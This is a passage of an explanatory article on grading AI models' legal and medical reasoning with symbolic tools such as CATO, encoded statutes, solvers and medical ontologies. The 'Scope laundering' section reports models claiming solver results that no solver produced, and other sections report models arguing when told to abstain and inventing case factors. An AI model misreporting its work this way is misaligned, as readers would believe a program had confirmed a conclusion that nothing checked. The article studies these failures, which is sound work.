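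| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3 235B, reasoning | 79% | 34% | 38% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77% | 23% | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 65% | 11% | 18% |
| Qwen3 235B, non-reasoning | 30% | 0% | 1% |

The non-reasoning version of Qwen3 has the same number of parameters as the reasoning version but was not trained to produce a long reasoning trace before answering. It listed distinctions just as well, but it failed almost completely when it had to trace paths through the hierarchy. Its 30 percent score on significance is hard to interpret because the instructions ask for a single true-or-false verdict, while the paper describes scoring a pair of verdicts, one on emphasising and one on downplaying. The score is close to guessing if pairs were scored, but well below chance if single verdicts were, which would suggest that the model consistently misread the rule.

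### How much of the drop comes from the scoring?

Strict scoring may explain much of what Zhang and colleagues describe as a collapse in the scores for finding all significant distinctions. The task is scored by exact match, so one mistake counts as much as four. Suppose a pair of cases has four distinctions, as in the example the paper analyses, and a model judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. It then gets the whole list right with probability p⁴. For the reasoning version of Qwen3, 0.79⁴ is about 0.38, close to its actual score of 34 percent. It may have judged each distinction nearly as well as before, with the strict scoring producing most of the drop. The same calculation accounts for much of the drop in gpt-oss-120b and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

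Compounding errors do not explain GPT-5's score of 23 percent. If it judged each distinction with 92.1 percent accuracy and its errors were independent, it would get all four distinctions in a pair right about 72 percent of the time (0.921⁴). Two cases with four factors each can have at most eight distinctions, and even with eight the expected score would be about 52 percent. Dropping the assumption of independence doesn't close the gap either. If each of eight judgments is wrong 7.9 percent of the time, at most 8 × 7.9 = 63 percent of the lists can contain an error, so at least 37 percent would be right. GPT-5's judgments of individual distinctions must therefore have been less accurate when it had to find them all. With four distinctions per pair and independent errors, their accuracy would have been about 69 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro's judgments probably became less accurate too.

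There are at least two possible reasons. The researchers tailored the generated cases to each task, so the distinctions in the hardest task may themselves have been harder. Or the models may have worked through each one less carefully. GPT-5 used an average of 3,189 tokens (word fragments) to reason about a single distinction and 7,025 for the full list, which is little more than twice as many for perhaps four times the work. The published scores aren't enough to tell these explanations apart, but counting the correct distinctions in each list would help.

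The ranking also changes. GPT-5 led clearly on single distinctions, but on full lists it got 59 of 253 right, about the same as gpt-oss-120b (57) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (55). The reasoning version of Qwen3 got 86.

### What a step check finds

One error shows why it helps to look at individual steps. gpt-oss-120b compared a new case with an earlier one that the plaintiff had lost, and correctly found four distinctions. One was F18, identical products, which applied only to the new case. F18 supports the plaintiff on whether the defendant used the information (I112) and whether the defendant obtained it improperly (I110). The model looked for anything else in the earlier case that supported the plaintiff on these issues, decided there was nothing, and called F18 significant.

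But the earlier case contained F22, invasive techniques, which strongly supports I110 through concern C111. The defendant can therefore downplay F18 by noting that the earlier plaintiff also had evidence of improper means and still lost. Comparing the trace with the hierarchy shows that the model applied the right rule but missed one path, from F22 through C111 to I110. This error needs a different remedy from a misunderstood rule, such as making the model list every factor below an issue before it decides that the issue has no support.

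The reasoning version of Qwen3 was more methodical on the same pair. It restated the definitions several times and worked through the concerns one by one. For example, it correctly found that a defendant could downplay disclosure in a public forum (F27), because the new case had other evidence that the plaintiff had not kept the secret.

However, Zhang and colleagues found the missed path by reading two models' traces on a single pair of cases, and their accuracy scores cover only the answers. The solver already works out every path, so it could in principle check the steps in all the traces, which would show how often missed paths cause the errors.

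### Do longer traces mean worse reasoning?

The title of *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* refers to a second finding, that models can use more tokens when they are wrong than when they are right. When judging a single distinction, GPT-5 used an average of 4,456 tokens on the cases it got wrong, 45 percent more than the 3,081 it used on those it got right. The paper calls this pattern consistent, but Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception. On single distinctions, it used about the same number of tokens whether it was right or wrong, and on full lists it used more when it was right (7,371 against 6,896).

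Where longer reasoning accompanies more errors, the difficulty of the cases probably explains both, so the pattern doesn't show that longer reasoning causes mistakes. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to vary the length of reasoning on the same cases. The closest thing to such a test is the comparison between the two versions of Qwen3, in which the version that reasons at length did far better. Across different models, length is a poor guide to accuracy. The reasoning version of Qwen3 used three times as many tokens as GPT-5 on single distinctions and scored lower, but it used more than twice as many on full lists and scored higher.

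### Writing the argument

Models can also fail in other ways when they write legal arguments. *Measuring Faithfulness and Abstention*, a 2025 study also led by Li Zhang, tested eight models on writing HYPO's three-part argument. Each task consisted of a new trade-secret case and two precedents, with about 12 factors per case. In 30 tasks, both sides had a suitable precedent. In another 30, the precedents came in reverse order, so the model had to work out which one helped which side. In a third set of 30, the new case shared no factor with either precedent, and the model had instructions to say so and stop.

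GPT-4.1 extracted the factors from each argument, and a comparison with the case descriptions gave two scores:

- **Avoiding invented factors** = 1 − (factors attributed to a case that doesn't have them ÷ all factors in the three cases).
- **Use of factors** = factors correctly mentioned ÷ all factors in the three cases.

When an argument was possible, every model scored above 90 percent on avoiding invented factors, and GPT-4o reached 99.6 percent on the standard tasks. Scores for using factors varied much more, from 42 percent for GPT-4o mini to 85 percent for GPT-4o on the same tasks.

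The first score is lenient because it divides by the number of factors available, not the number the model mentioned, so a model that wrote nothing would score 100 percent. We can use the two scores together to roughly estimate the share of mentioned factors that were wrong. On the standard tasks, it is under 1 percent for GPT-4o, about 7 percent for GPT-4o mini and about 12 percent for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. A model can therefore score above 90 percent while getting roughly one in eight of the factors it mentions wrong. Some of these errors are real factors assigned to the wrong case. For example, GPT-4o once listed the defendant's knowledge of confidentiality as a factor in a precedent that lacked it.

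The low use of factors may partly reflect the set-up. Models without a separate reasoning stage had to cover about 36 factors, with names as long as "Outsider-disclosures-restricted", within 500 tokens. Zhang and colleagues considered this limit sufficient, but in a follow-up with about five factors per case and a limit of 1,000 tokens, use of factors rose from 54 to 93 percent for Llama 4 Maverick and from 42 to 77 percent for GPT-4o mini. Mentioning every factor is also not always better, because good advocates often leave out their weaker points.

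GPT-4.1's extraction errors can distort both scores. Zhang and colleagues write that spot checks indicated high accuracy but give no error rate. Extraction was fairly easy here because the arguments mostly cited factors by code and name. Extraction from ordinary legal prose would run into the linking problems that affect medical texts.

### Knowing when not to argue

The models failed most clearly when there was no shared factor to build an analogy on. They were instructed to stop in these tasks, but argued anyway in 174 of 240. GPT-4o stopped in 26 of its 30 tasks, QwQ-32B in 17, Llama 4 Maverick in 15, a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs in 7 and Llama 3 70B in 1. The other three models never stopped.

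In one trace, the DeepSeek-trained model wrote that it should stop if the cases shared no factors. It then wrongly claimed that security measures and knowledge of confidentiality were present in both the new case and the precedent. A program can catch this error immediately by comparing the two cases' factor lists. In many other failures, the models cited factors that were present in the new case, so they ignored an instruction but didn't invent any facts.

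Zhang and Ashley (2025), in *Mitigating Manipulation and Enhancing Persuasion*, tested whether dividing the work among three copies of a model would help. One copy writes each part of the argument. A second, the "factor analyst", compares that part with the factors of the cases and can stop the system. A third suggests improvements to the wording. The writer may revise each part once. Zhang and Ashley tested four models this way on 90 tasks of each type.

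When the cases shared no factors, the share of tasks in which the system correctly stopped rose from 0 to 13 percent with GPT-4o, 0 to 27 percent with GPT-4o mini, 0 to 42 percent with Llama 4 Scout and 6 to 88 percent with Llama 4 Maverick. Giving a single copy more detailed instructions helped much less, reaching at most 18 percent. In these tasks, all four models also invented fewer factors when the work was divided than when a single copy did it all.

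On its own, GPT-4o never abstained in this study, although it had abstained in 87 percent of tasks in the earlier one. The later study used different prompts and smaller cases, so abstention rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the task. It is also odd to use a language model to check whether two lists share an entry, since a few lines of code can do this without error. The system whose factor analyst ran on GPT-4o let an unfounded argument through 87 percent of the time.

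The system did better on "mismatched" tasks, in which the precedents' outcomes conflict with their assigned roles. It stopped in 73 to 92 percent of these, depending on the model, while single copies almost never did. But stopping isn't obviously right here. In Zhang and Ashley's example, the new plaintiff's nondisclosure agreement did not specify what was confidential, and the precedent meant for the defendant is a case that a plaintiff won despite the same weakness. The new plaintiff could cite it to show that a vague agreement doesn't necessarily defeat a claim, much as HYPO cited *Data General* to show that 6,000 disclosures didn't. AcaWiki's *Evaluating a learning environment for case-based argumentation skills* lists this among the eight argument moves that CATO teaches. The argument would be weak because the earlier plaintiff had more factors in its favour, but the answer key counts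 any attempt to make it as a failure.

### From lists of factors to real disputes

In all of these experiments, the models received each case as a ready-made list of factors. This isolates one skill, because a model that misses a path can't have done so by misreading a witness statement. But the experiments leave out a large part of a lawyer's work, which is deciding which factors the facts support. The remaining task is close to tracing a diagram, and a model that could write and run code might solve it with a short program, as the researchers did.

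Zhang and colleagues suspect that models have the same weakness with ordinary legal texts, where adapting arguments from their training data can hide it. But realistic descriptions might also help a model reason, because they contain cues that codes such as F18 do not. These experiments don't directly support either possibility.

It is also uncertain how well the answer key matches what lawyers would say. Al-Abdulkarim and colleagues reproduce a comparison on actual trade-secret cases in which a program based on CATO picked the right winner in 152, picked the wrong one in 19 and gave no answer in 22, even though CATO was meant for teaching, not prediction. But factors can predict who wins without showing which distinctions a judge would find significant. To find that out, researchers would need lawyers to judge a sample of the generated pairs. Zhang and colleagues list more involvement of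 legal experts as future work. Aleven and Ashley themselves called CATO's model plausible but limited in *Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain* (1995). AcaWiki reports that CATO prepared students less well for writing a legal memo, which also suggests a limit.

The models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer ones. The nearest recent evidence, *Machina Pauliana* (2026), comes from a different area of law. It uses real Dutch insolvency cases about whether a transaction can be undone because it harmed creditors. Three language models read the facts and decide whether each legal criterion is met, and a program derives the verdict from their decisions. In one case, GPT-5.5 distinguished a precedent by treating a payment as the correction of a bank's mistake and, like the court, found no harm to creditors.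 But giving the models more earlier decisions did not reliably improve their results. In another case, all three found it unproven that the debtor knew the transaction would harm creditors, so the program reached the wrong verdict even though it applied its rules correctly.

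## Can statutes and contracts written as logic grade legal reasoning?

A statute consists largely of written rules, so encoding it as a knowledge base takes less work than encoding a line of precedents. Programmers have encoded citizenship, tax and welfare law. When a result depends on dates, amounts and family relationships, an encoded statute can be used to check a model's reasoning step by step. Encoding helps much less when the result depends on a word such as "reasonable" or on something a contract does not state.

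### The British Nationality Act as a program

Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986), in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, describe how they translated most of a 1981 citizenship law into a form of logic that Prolog can run. Fariba Sadri, then a student, encoded about 50 of the Act's 73 pages in two months without help from a lawyer. The complete translation has about 500 rules. The first comes to this:

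> A person is a British citizen if the person was born in the United Kingdom after the Act took effect, and at least one parent was then a British citizen or settled in the United Kingdom.

Like MYCIN, the program works backwards from a question to the facts it needs. To determine whether Peter is a citizen, it asks where and when he was born, who his father is and whether the father qualifies. It can then list the rule and the facts behind its answer. A checker could compare that list with a model's reasoning and find, for example, that the reasoning left out the parents.

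The translation took trial and error. A later subsection gives some people who are not yet citizens a right to register, so the team had to rewrite the first rules to record when and under which subsection a person became a citizen. The Act also doesn't specify when an abandoned baby becomes a citizen, so the team chose the day someone finds the baby. Sergot and colleagues compare such choices to the axioms of a mathematical theory, which nobody can derive from anything more basic. A model that chose the baby's date of birth instead would contradict the program, even though its answer would be consistent with the Act.

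The rule about abandoned babies is also defeasible, meaning that exceptions can override it. The law presumes that a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom was born there to a qualifying parent, unless someone shows otherwise. If the parents are later found and neither qualifies, the program has to withdraw its conclusion. In ordinary logic, a new fact never removes an old conclusion, so the program uses negation as failure, a form of the closed-world assumption that treats an exception as absent if every attempt to prove it fails.

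The Act does not define some of its terms, including "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English". The program assumes that such conditions hold and qualifies its answer, as in "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character." A grader built this way could check all the reasoning that builds on the vague term, but a person would have to judge Peter's character.

### A tax calculation, step by step

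Tax law has fewer conditions of that kind. *A Dataset for Statutory Reasoning in Tax Law Entailment and Question Answering* (Holzenberger, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2020) introduced SARA, a test based on nine simplified sections of the US tax code. In 276 of its cases, the task is to decide whether a provision applies, and in another 100 it is to calculate how much tax someone owes. The researchers translated both the statutes and the cases into Prolog by hand, and the resulting program answers every question correctly.

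An invented case shows what such a program can check. Dana is blind, has no dependants and is legally separated from her husband by court decree. She has $30,750 of income left after every deduction except the one for blindness. Under SARA's version of the code, a person separated by decree does not count as married. A blind taxpayer can deduct $600, or $750 if unmarried, so Dana's taxable income is $30,000. An unmarried person with taxable income between $22,100 and $53,500 pays $3,315 plus 28 percent of the amount above $22,100. Dana therefore owes $3,315 + 0.28 × ($30,000 − $22,100) = $5,527.

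Suppose a model correctly treats Dana as unmarried but overlooks the higher deduction.

| Step | Encoded statute | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status | Unmarried | Unmarried |
| Deduction for blindness | $750 | $600 |
| Taxable income | $30,000 | $30,150 |
| Income above $22,100 | $7,900 | $8,050 |
| Tax | $5,527 | $5,569 |

Four of the five steps are wrong if the checker compares each figure with the program's, but only the deduction is wrong if it recalculates each step from the model's previous figure. The second method is better for finding the fault, but the tax office will care whether the figures are right, which the first method checks. *TaxCalcBench* (2025) follows the first, stricter approach. It compares the most important lines of a model's tax return with those from a commercial tax engine, and counts the return as correct only if all of them match.

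The program cannot check whether Dana's eyesight is poor enough to count as blindness, because whoever encoded the case entered her blindness as a fact. Holzenberger and colleagues also had to add some knowledge that the statutes leave out, such as that a marriage ends when a spouse dies. They omitted some highly specific provisions and references to the rest of the tax code, so SARA's answers are not reliable tax advice.

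### What encoded rules add, and what errors cost

*Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2025) uses SARA's 100 tax calculations to test whether encoded law can help models as well as grade them. In the first set-up, a model read the statutes and calculated the tax directly. In the second, it translated both the law and the facts into Prolog, and a Prolog engine did the calculation. In the third, it received the researchers' encoding of the statutes and five similar cases they had already translated, so it only had to translate the facts. An answer had to be right to the dollar. If the program failed to run, the system gave no answer. The table shows correct, wrong and missing answers, in that order.

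| Model | Direct calculation | Model encodes law and facts | Researchers' encoding of the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22 / 78 / 0 | 11 / 43 / 46 | 78 / 18 / 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 26 / 0 | 38 / 10 / 52 | 40 / 16 / 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 48 / 52 / 0 | 39 / 31 / 30 | 87 / 8 / 5 |
| o3 | 56 / 44 / 0 | 75 / 15 / 10 | 81 / 13 / 6 |
| GPT-5 | 76 / 24 / 0 | 53 / 13 / 34 | 86 / 9 / 5 |

The researchers' encoding helped most with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1, which do not reason at length before answering. DeepSeek-R1, which does reason at length, scored much lower with the encoding than without it. Jurayj and colleagues suggest that training on long reasoning may make a model worse at the simpler job of copying a translation pattern. However, the third set-up has a built-in advantage because the models received the same encoding that the answer key is based on, so a mistake in it would never show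 up as a wrong answer.

The researchers also estimated what the errors would cost a company that took responsibility for them. If the system overstates the tax, the company pays the whole overstatement. If it understates the tax by more than $5,000 or 10 percent of the true amount, whichever is larger, the company pays a penalty of 20 percent of the shortfall. Smaller understatements cost nothing. A missing answer costs $270, the average amount an American spends on filing. The model's $42 overstatement of Dana's tax would therefore cost the company $42, but an understatement of the same size would cost nothing.

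With the researchers' encoding, the average cost per return was $15.78 for GPT-5 and $247.99 for GPT-4.1, although GPT-4.1 got one more case right. The margin of error on GPT-4.1's average is larger than the average itself, so a few very expensive mistakes probably account for the high figure. Counting correct answers is evidently a poor way to judge how much harm the wrong ones do.

Another option is to run the system twice and accept an answer only if both runs agree. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from nine to six but raised missing answers from five to ten. The paper's text gives the $15.78 figure for this version, but its table lists $29.28. The table must be right, because ten missing answers at $270 each already add $27 per return. The most cautious combination accepted an answer only if GPT-4.1's direct calculation matched the result from the encoded statutes. It made no mistakes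 but answered only 47 of the 100 questions. None of these figures include the cost of encoding the law.

### Errors in the answer key

Reference programs for tax law can contain mistakes. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) re-examines the 300 tax problems in RuleArena, a test of whether models can follow complicated rules. The original reference program allowed one line of the tax form to go below zero, which the rules forbid. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 reference answers, enough to move a model's score by up to nine percentage points.

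To find such errors, researchers need something to compare the encoded law with. *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) reports that the closest studies use the government's own code, another tax calculator, the encoded rules themselves, or a single official outcome. None of these studies tests encoded rules against independent records of real outcomes as the law changes. Agreement between two calculators is some evidence that both are correct, but their programmers may have misread the same provision in the same way.

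### Checking the reasons that agencies give

When a California county refuses or stops food assistance under the state's CalFresh programme, it must send the person a notice giving its reasons. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) checks these reasons against the regulations. OpenAI's o1 model translates each regulation into a logical rule with a citation, then translates the county's explanation the same way. A solver tests whether the rules, the facts, the explanation and the decision can all be true together. If they can't, it returns a small set of conflicting rules, so the applicant or a reviewer knows where to look. The method works whether a caseworker or a computer made the decision.

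In one case, San Diego County stopped a man's benefits because his income was too high. He earned $728.11 a month and received $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits. The total of $2,678.41 was above the $2,082 limit in the encoded case, so the explanation passed. When the researchers changed the decision to "eligible" without changing the explanation, the solver found a contradiction and identified the regulation on income limits.

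This test covered 50 published appeal decisions, ten on each of five topics, and the same 50 with the decision reversed. The solver gave the expected result every time for income, residency, citizenship and resources, and 90 percent of the time for student status. It was less accurate at identifying which regulation a faulty explanation had violated. F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, ranged from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship.

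Reversing the decision in a notice is an easy test, since a notice that grants benefits because someone earns too much is plainly wrong. Counties are more likely to refuse benefits for a bad reason, and the framework may miss that. The solver only checks for contradictions, so an explanation that the regulations don't support still passes if it doesn't contradict them. None of the three rules printed in the paper establishes that a person is eligible. If the other rules are similar, a baseless refusal wouldn't contradict any of them.

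One of the printed rules is also wrong. The regulation requires students to have an exemption to receive benefits, but the rule states that every student has one. If a county correctly refused a student without an exemption, the facts would contradict the rule and the solver would mark the refusal as an error. A language model wrote these rules, and errors like this are a good reason to have a lawyer read them before anyone relies on the results.

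### Contracts under strict logic

Contracts raise a further problem, because their drafters expect readers to fill in what is obvious. ContractNLI, a test built from 607 real confidentiality agreements, pairs contract passages with statements about them. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) relabelled 400 of these examples under strict logical definitions. Their labels are entailment, which corresponds to the verdict "supported", contradiction ("contradicted") and neutral ("not covered"). A passage P entails a statement H if "P and not H" is unsatisfiable, meaning that no possible situation makes P true and H false. It contradicts H if "P and H" is unsatisfiable.

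In one example, the contract allows the recipient to use confidential information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. The hypothesis is that the recipient may not use it for any purpose other than those stated in the agreement. The strict label is neutral, though many readers would accept the hypothesis, because the other party might have explained the purpose over the phone and never put it in the agreement. The recipient could then use the information for that purpose without breaching the contract, which would make the hypothesis false.

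Under these definitions, 71 labels changed from entailment to neutral, 18 from contradiction to neutral, and only 20 in any other way. The share of examples that changed is unclear because the text gives 400 relabelled examples, but the totals in the table of changes add up to 500. The 109 changes are 27 percent of 400 or 22 percent of 500. The final dataset has 610 examples because the researchers added reworded versions of some. With either total, a model that reasons as the original annotators did would lose marks on many examples under strict logic.

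The strict labels also involve judgement. Two annotators agreed on 81 percent of the examples, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.627, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They disagreed mostly about whether a hypothesis was entailed or neutral, and a logician settled those cases.

The researchers then tested five models in four ways. They asked for a label directly, first with the annotators' guidelines and then with a more structured prompt. Next, they had the model translate the passage and the hypothesis into logical formulas and classify the formulas. Finally, they ran the formulas through the widely used solver Z3. The table shows the accuracy of each method.

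| Model | Guidelines | Structured prompt | Model classifies formulas | Solver classifies formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.1% | 53.2% | 83.0% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 68.4% | 62.2% | 64.2% | 45.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.0% | 58.8% | 65.3% | 60.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 65.1% | 61.5% | 69.1% | 48.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 42.1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that formal structure improves accuracy, but it did so for only three of the five models. DeepSeek and gpt-oss did slightly better with the guidelines alone. The solver scored low partly because some of the code was broken. Even after three rounds of repair, 23.6 percent of DeepSeek's programs and 15.6 percent of Qwen's were unusable, and these apparently count as wrong answers. Without them, the solver's accuracy would be about 59 percent for DeepSeek and 57 percent for Qwen.

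The published figures for Claude conflict. The solver's accuracy is listed as 74.5 percent, but the breakdown of its errors adds up to only 12 percent, which would mean an accuracy of 88 percent. In that case, the solver did better than the model, not worse. Llama's figures are also inconsistent, because its solver accuracy and error rate add up to more than 100 percent.

With the guidelines alone, the models called a neutral hypothesis entailed in 12 to 30 percent of all examples. For most models, the solver more often made the opposite mistake, calling an entailed hypothesis neutral, usually because the formulas left out a necessary assumption. A model that grades legal reasoning will therefore tend to accept conclusions that don't follow, while a solver will tend to reject some that do.

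### Scope laundering

Models can also report a formal result without doing the formal reasoning, which Wang and colleagues call scope laundering. They counted cases where a model reported that its formulas gave an entailment or a contradiction, but the solver returned neutral for the same formulas. The rate ranged from 15.3 percent for gpt-oss to 52.5 percent for Qwen, though Qwen's rate falls to 28.6 percent if unusable formulas are left out.

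A mismatch proves that the reported label did not come from the solver, but the model may still have worked through the formulas by hand and made a mistake. The paper describes the task in one place as reasoning directly over the formulas and in another as running the solver. The reported result looks like a false claim only under the second description. The rate also misses any model that correctly guessed the solver's output.

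A laundered answer can still be correct, because a model may fill a gap in the formulas with a sensible assumption. This could explain some cases in which models scored higher than the solver. But a laundered answer is useless as a check, since the reader thinks a program has confirmed the conclusion when none has. Whoever runs the check should run the solver separately and use its output directly.

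The models also occasionally made the reverse mistake. In 0.7 to 4.4 percent of cases, they missed an entailment or a contradiction that the solver correctly found in the same formulas.

### Thresholds and vague terms

The numbers in a rule often depend on a judgement, even though rules with numbers look easiest to encode. CalFresh counts only income that is "reasonably anticipated", which the regulations explain as reasonably certain to arrive. The man in San Diego testified that his unemployment benefits might end that month. Without them, his monthly income would have been $728.11, well below both limits in the appeal decision ($1,354 and $2,082). The solver can compare his income with the limit only after someone decides which income to count.

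Terms such as "reasonable" have what legal philosophers call open texture, meaning that no definition settles in advance how they apply to every case. An encoder can replace such a term with a fixed test, for example by treating income as reasonably anticipated if it arrived in each of the last three months. The program can then grade every case, but only against the encoder's rule, which a court might reject.

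Contracts rely on unstated assumptions even where no term is especially vague. In another of Wang and colleagues' examples, a duty of confidentiality covers all information, in whatever form a party discloses or records it. The hypothesis that confidential information may include things said aloud is neutral under the strict definitions, because the contract doesn't state that speech is a form of disclosure. Most lawyers would probably find that absurd. The person encoding the contract can fix it by adding that one premise.

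It is difficult to add the harmless premises without adding harmful ones. When the researchers asked models to write down the background assumptions of a contract, the models also invented some. For example, one clause required the parties to return materials on request, but the model's translation added permissions and obligations that outlast the contract and were not in the clause.

Wang and colleagues propose that the solver find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change a neutral verdict, and that a lawyer then accept or reject them. They haven't tested this, but it seems more promising than letting the model choose its own assumptions. The proposal resembles the qualified answers of the British Nationality Act program, which left a person to decide whether Peter was of good character.

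### Encoding exceptions

Exceptions are easier to handle than vague terms, as long as it is clear which rule prevails. Sergot and colleagues added each exception to the general rule as a further condition: a person becomes a citizen under one subsection if the next subsection does not prevent it. Defeasible logic keeps the two rules separate and ranks them. Nananukul, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LOGicalThought*, illustrate this with birds:

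1. **Bird rule:** if X is a bird, X eats worms.
2. **Penguin rule:** if X is a penguin, X does not eat worms.
3. **Priority:** the penguin rule overrides the bird rule.

Both rules apply to a penguin and they conflict, so the program follows the one with priority. The encoder can add another exception later without changing the bird rule. In Dana's case, the $600 deduction would be the general rule, and the $750 deduction for unmarried people would override it. A checker could then report that the model had applied a valid rule but missed its exception, which is more helpful than reporting only that the total is wrong.

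*LOGicalThought* uses such rules to support a model. The model selects the relevant provisions, maps their concepts and writes a program in ErgoAI, a language with built-in priorities between rules. After ErgoAI runs the program, the model reads the code and results and gives the final answer, so that answer can differ from a correct result from the logic.

Nananukul and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and early 2025 on SARA, ContractNLI, reports of clinical trials and the rulebook of the game Dungeons & Dragons. GPT-4o had rewritten the test statements to include negations, if-then claims and exceptions. The method beat every ordinary way of prompting in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and test. On average, it scored 4.4 percentage points higher than the best of them and 11.8 points higher than their average, and the weaker models gained most.

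The method was designed to handle exceptions, but it improved accuracy on them least. Its largest gains over the best ordinary prompting on any one test were 13.2 points for if-then claims, 10.2 for negations and 5.5 for exceptions. Accuracy fell by 0.8 points on exceptions in contracts and by 3.2 points on negations in tax law.

In one of the published programs, the model mistranslated a tax provision about stepfathers and stepmothers. The rule it wrote describes a sibling of the person's parent, which is an uncle or aunt. The system discards any rule that ErgoAI cannot compile, but this one is valid code, so someone would have to compare the rule with the statute to catch the mistake.

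## What can medical expert systems and ontologies verify in a diagnosis?

A medical ontology can confirm that a model uses terms and categories correctly. A diagnostic expert system can also estimate how strongly a patient's findings point to a disease. Neither can establish which disease the patient has. Much recent work checks diagnostic reasoning against ontologies and similar graphs, but there is little evidence that this catches real clinical errors. Treatment guidelines written as decision trees allow firmer checks, because they specify what to do next for each kind of patient.

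### Definitions and strengths of evidence

SNOMED CT mostly records definitions and classes, which hold for every patient, so a program can apply them without weighing evidence. Diagnosis does require weighing evidence, because a finding such as fever occurs in hundreds of diseases and doesn't prove any of them. The builders of diagnostic systems therefore attached numbers to the links between findings and diseases.

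INTERNIST-1, which Jack Myers, Harry Pople and Randolph Miller developed at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1970s, used two numbers to link a finding to a disease. The first was an evoking strength from 0 to 5 for how strongly the finding suggests the disease, and the second was a frequency from 1 to 5 for how often patients with the disease have the finding. The two can differ widely. For example, most patients with influenza have a fever, but a fever alone is weak evidence of influenza. The program gave each disease points for the findings that the disease explained, and deducted points for expected findings that were absent and important findings that remained unexplained. Its successor, QMR (Quick Medical Reference), made the same knowledge available to physicians as a reference tool.

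DXplain, which Massachusetts General Hospital has developed since the 1980s, works in a similar way. *Dedicated AI Expert System vs Generative AI With Large Language Model* (Feldman, Hoffer and colleagues, 2025) reports that DXplain contains more than 2,680 disease profiles and 6,100 findings, with hundreds of thousands of data points about how they relate.

### One patient, two kinds of check

*DDXPlus* (Fansi Tchango, Goel and colleagues, 2022) includes the record of a computer-generated patient that illustrates the difference. A 79-year-old woman has stabbing chest pain that came on quickly. Her symptoms get worse with exertion and ease with rest. She smokes, has chronic lung disease, and once had a spontaneous pneumothorax, a lung that collapses without an injury. The record lists her true disease as another pneumothorax.

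A commercial rule-based program ranked the possible diagnoses from her findings. It put unstable angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) first at 26 percent and stable angina second at 20 percent. A heart attack, acid reflux and two other heart conditions came next, and pneumothorax was last of the seven at 6 percent.

Suppose a model reasons its way to angina. The table shows which steps each kind of knowledge base could check.

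| Step | Ontology | Diagnostic knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable angina is a kind of heart disease | Supported | Usually not covered |
| Angina can cause chest pain | Supported if the ontology links diseases to symptoms | Supported |
| These findings suggest angina more strongly than pneumothorax | Not covered | Supported |
| Angina is the most likely diagnosis | Not covered | Supported |
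| The patient has angina | Not covered | Not covered |

The earlier steps are all reasonable, but the last one is false. A doctor who reviewed the record said pneumothorax was atypical for such a patient but possible, and wanted more questions asked about her heart. Grading only against the true disease would therefore penalise a model for a sensible first guess.

A path in an ontology from chest pain to angina shows only that the two can occur together, and similar paths could lead to the other diseases on the list. To choose between them, a doctor needs to know how common each disease is in patients like this one, and how much more often each finding occurs with it than with its rivals. Bayes' rule combines the two:

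> odds after a finding = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the frequency of the finding in patients with the disease, divided by its frequency in patients with the rival diseases. If we treat the program's 6 percent as a probability, the odds of pneumothorax are 0.06 ÷ 0.94, or about 0.064. Suppose a doctor then hears no breath sounds on one side, and this is 20 times as common with pneumothorax as with the other six diseases. Multiplying the odds by 20 raises them to about 1.28, a probability of 56 percent. In an ontology, the path from absent breath sounds to pneumothorax might look the same as the path from chest pain, even though absent breath sounds are far stronger evidence.

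### Building a path in UMLS

The Unified Medical Language System (UMLS) of the US National Library of Medicine combines medical vocabularies and gives terms with the same meaning a single identifier, so "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" count as one concept. It also keeps the relations between concepts that the original vocabularies record. The result is a knowledge graph, a network of concepts joined by named relations.

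To build a path, a program links a finding and a diagnosis to their identifiers and searches for a chain of relations between them, often the shortest. For the 79-year-old woman, a chain could run from chest pain to the chest, then to the space around the lungs, then to pneumothorax, which occurs in that space. Every link is true, but a similar chain leads from chest pain to a broken rib. Researchers therefore restrict which relations a path may use, or have a language model discard irrelevant paths. Some also use UMLS paths to train models or to help them predict diagnoses.

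### VeriLLMed: comparing paths

*VeriLLMed* (Xiang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that compares a model's reasoning with paths of this kind, so that developers without medical training can find recurring errors. The tool uses a different graph, iBKH, which combines 18 biomedical sources, and focuses on the graph's 19,236 diseases and 1,361 symptoms.

GPT-5-mini answered 530 diagnostic questions from MedQA, a collection of medical licensing exam questions, and wrote its reasoning as chains of medical concepts. The tool links each concept to the graph by exact name if possible. Otherwise it accepts the most similar name above a high threshold, or has a language model choose from the closest candidates. To build the reference, it finds the shortest paths from the symptoms and diseases in the question to the correct answer, and a language model removes those that don't fit the case.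 It then looks for three kinds of error:

- **Relation error:** the model steps from A to B, but the graph has no path from A to B.
- **Branch error:** the model steps from A to B, and the graph has a path to the correct diagnosis from A but not from B.
- **Missing error:** the model leaves out a concept in the reference that has a path to the correct diagnosis but none to the model's answer.

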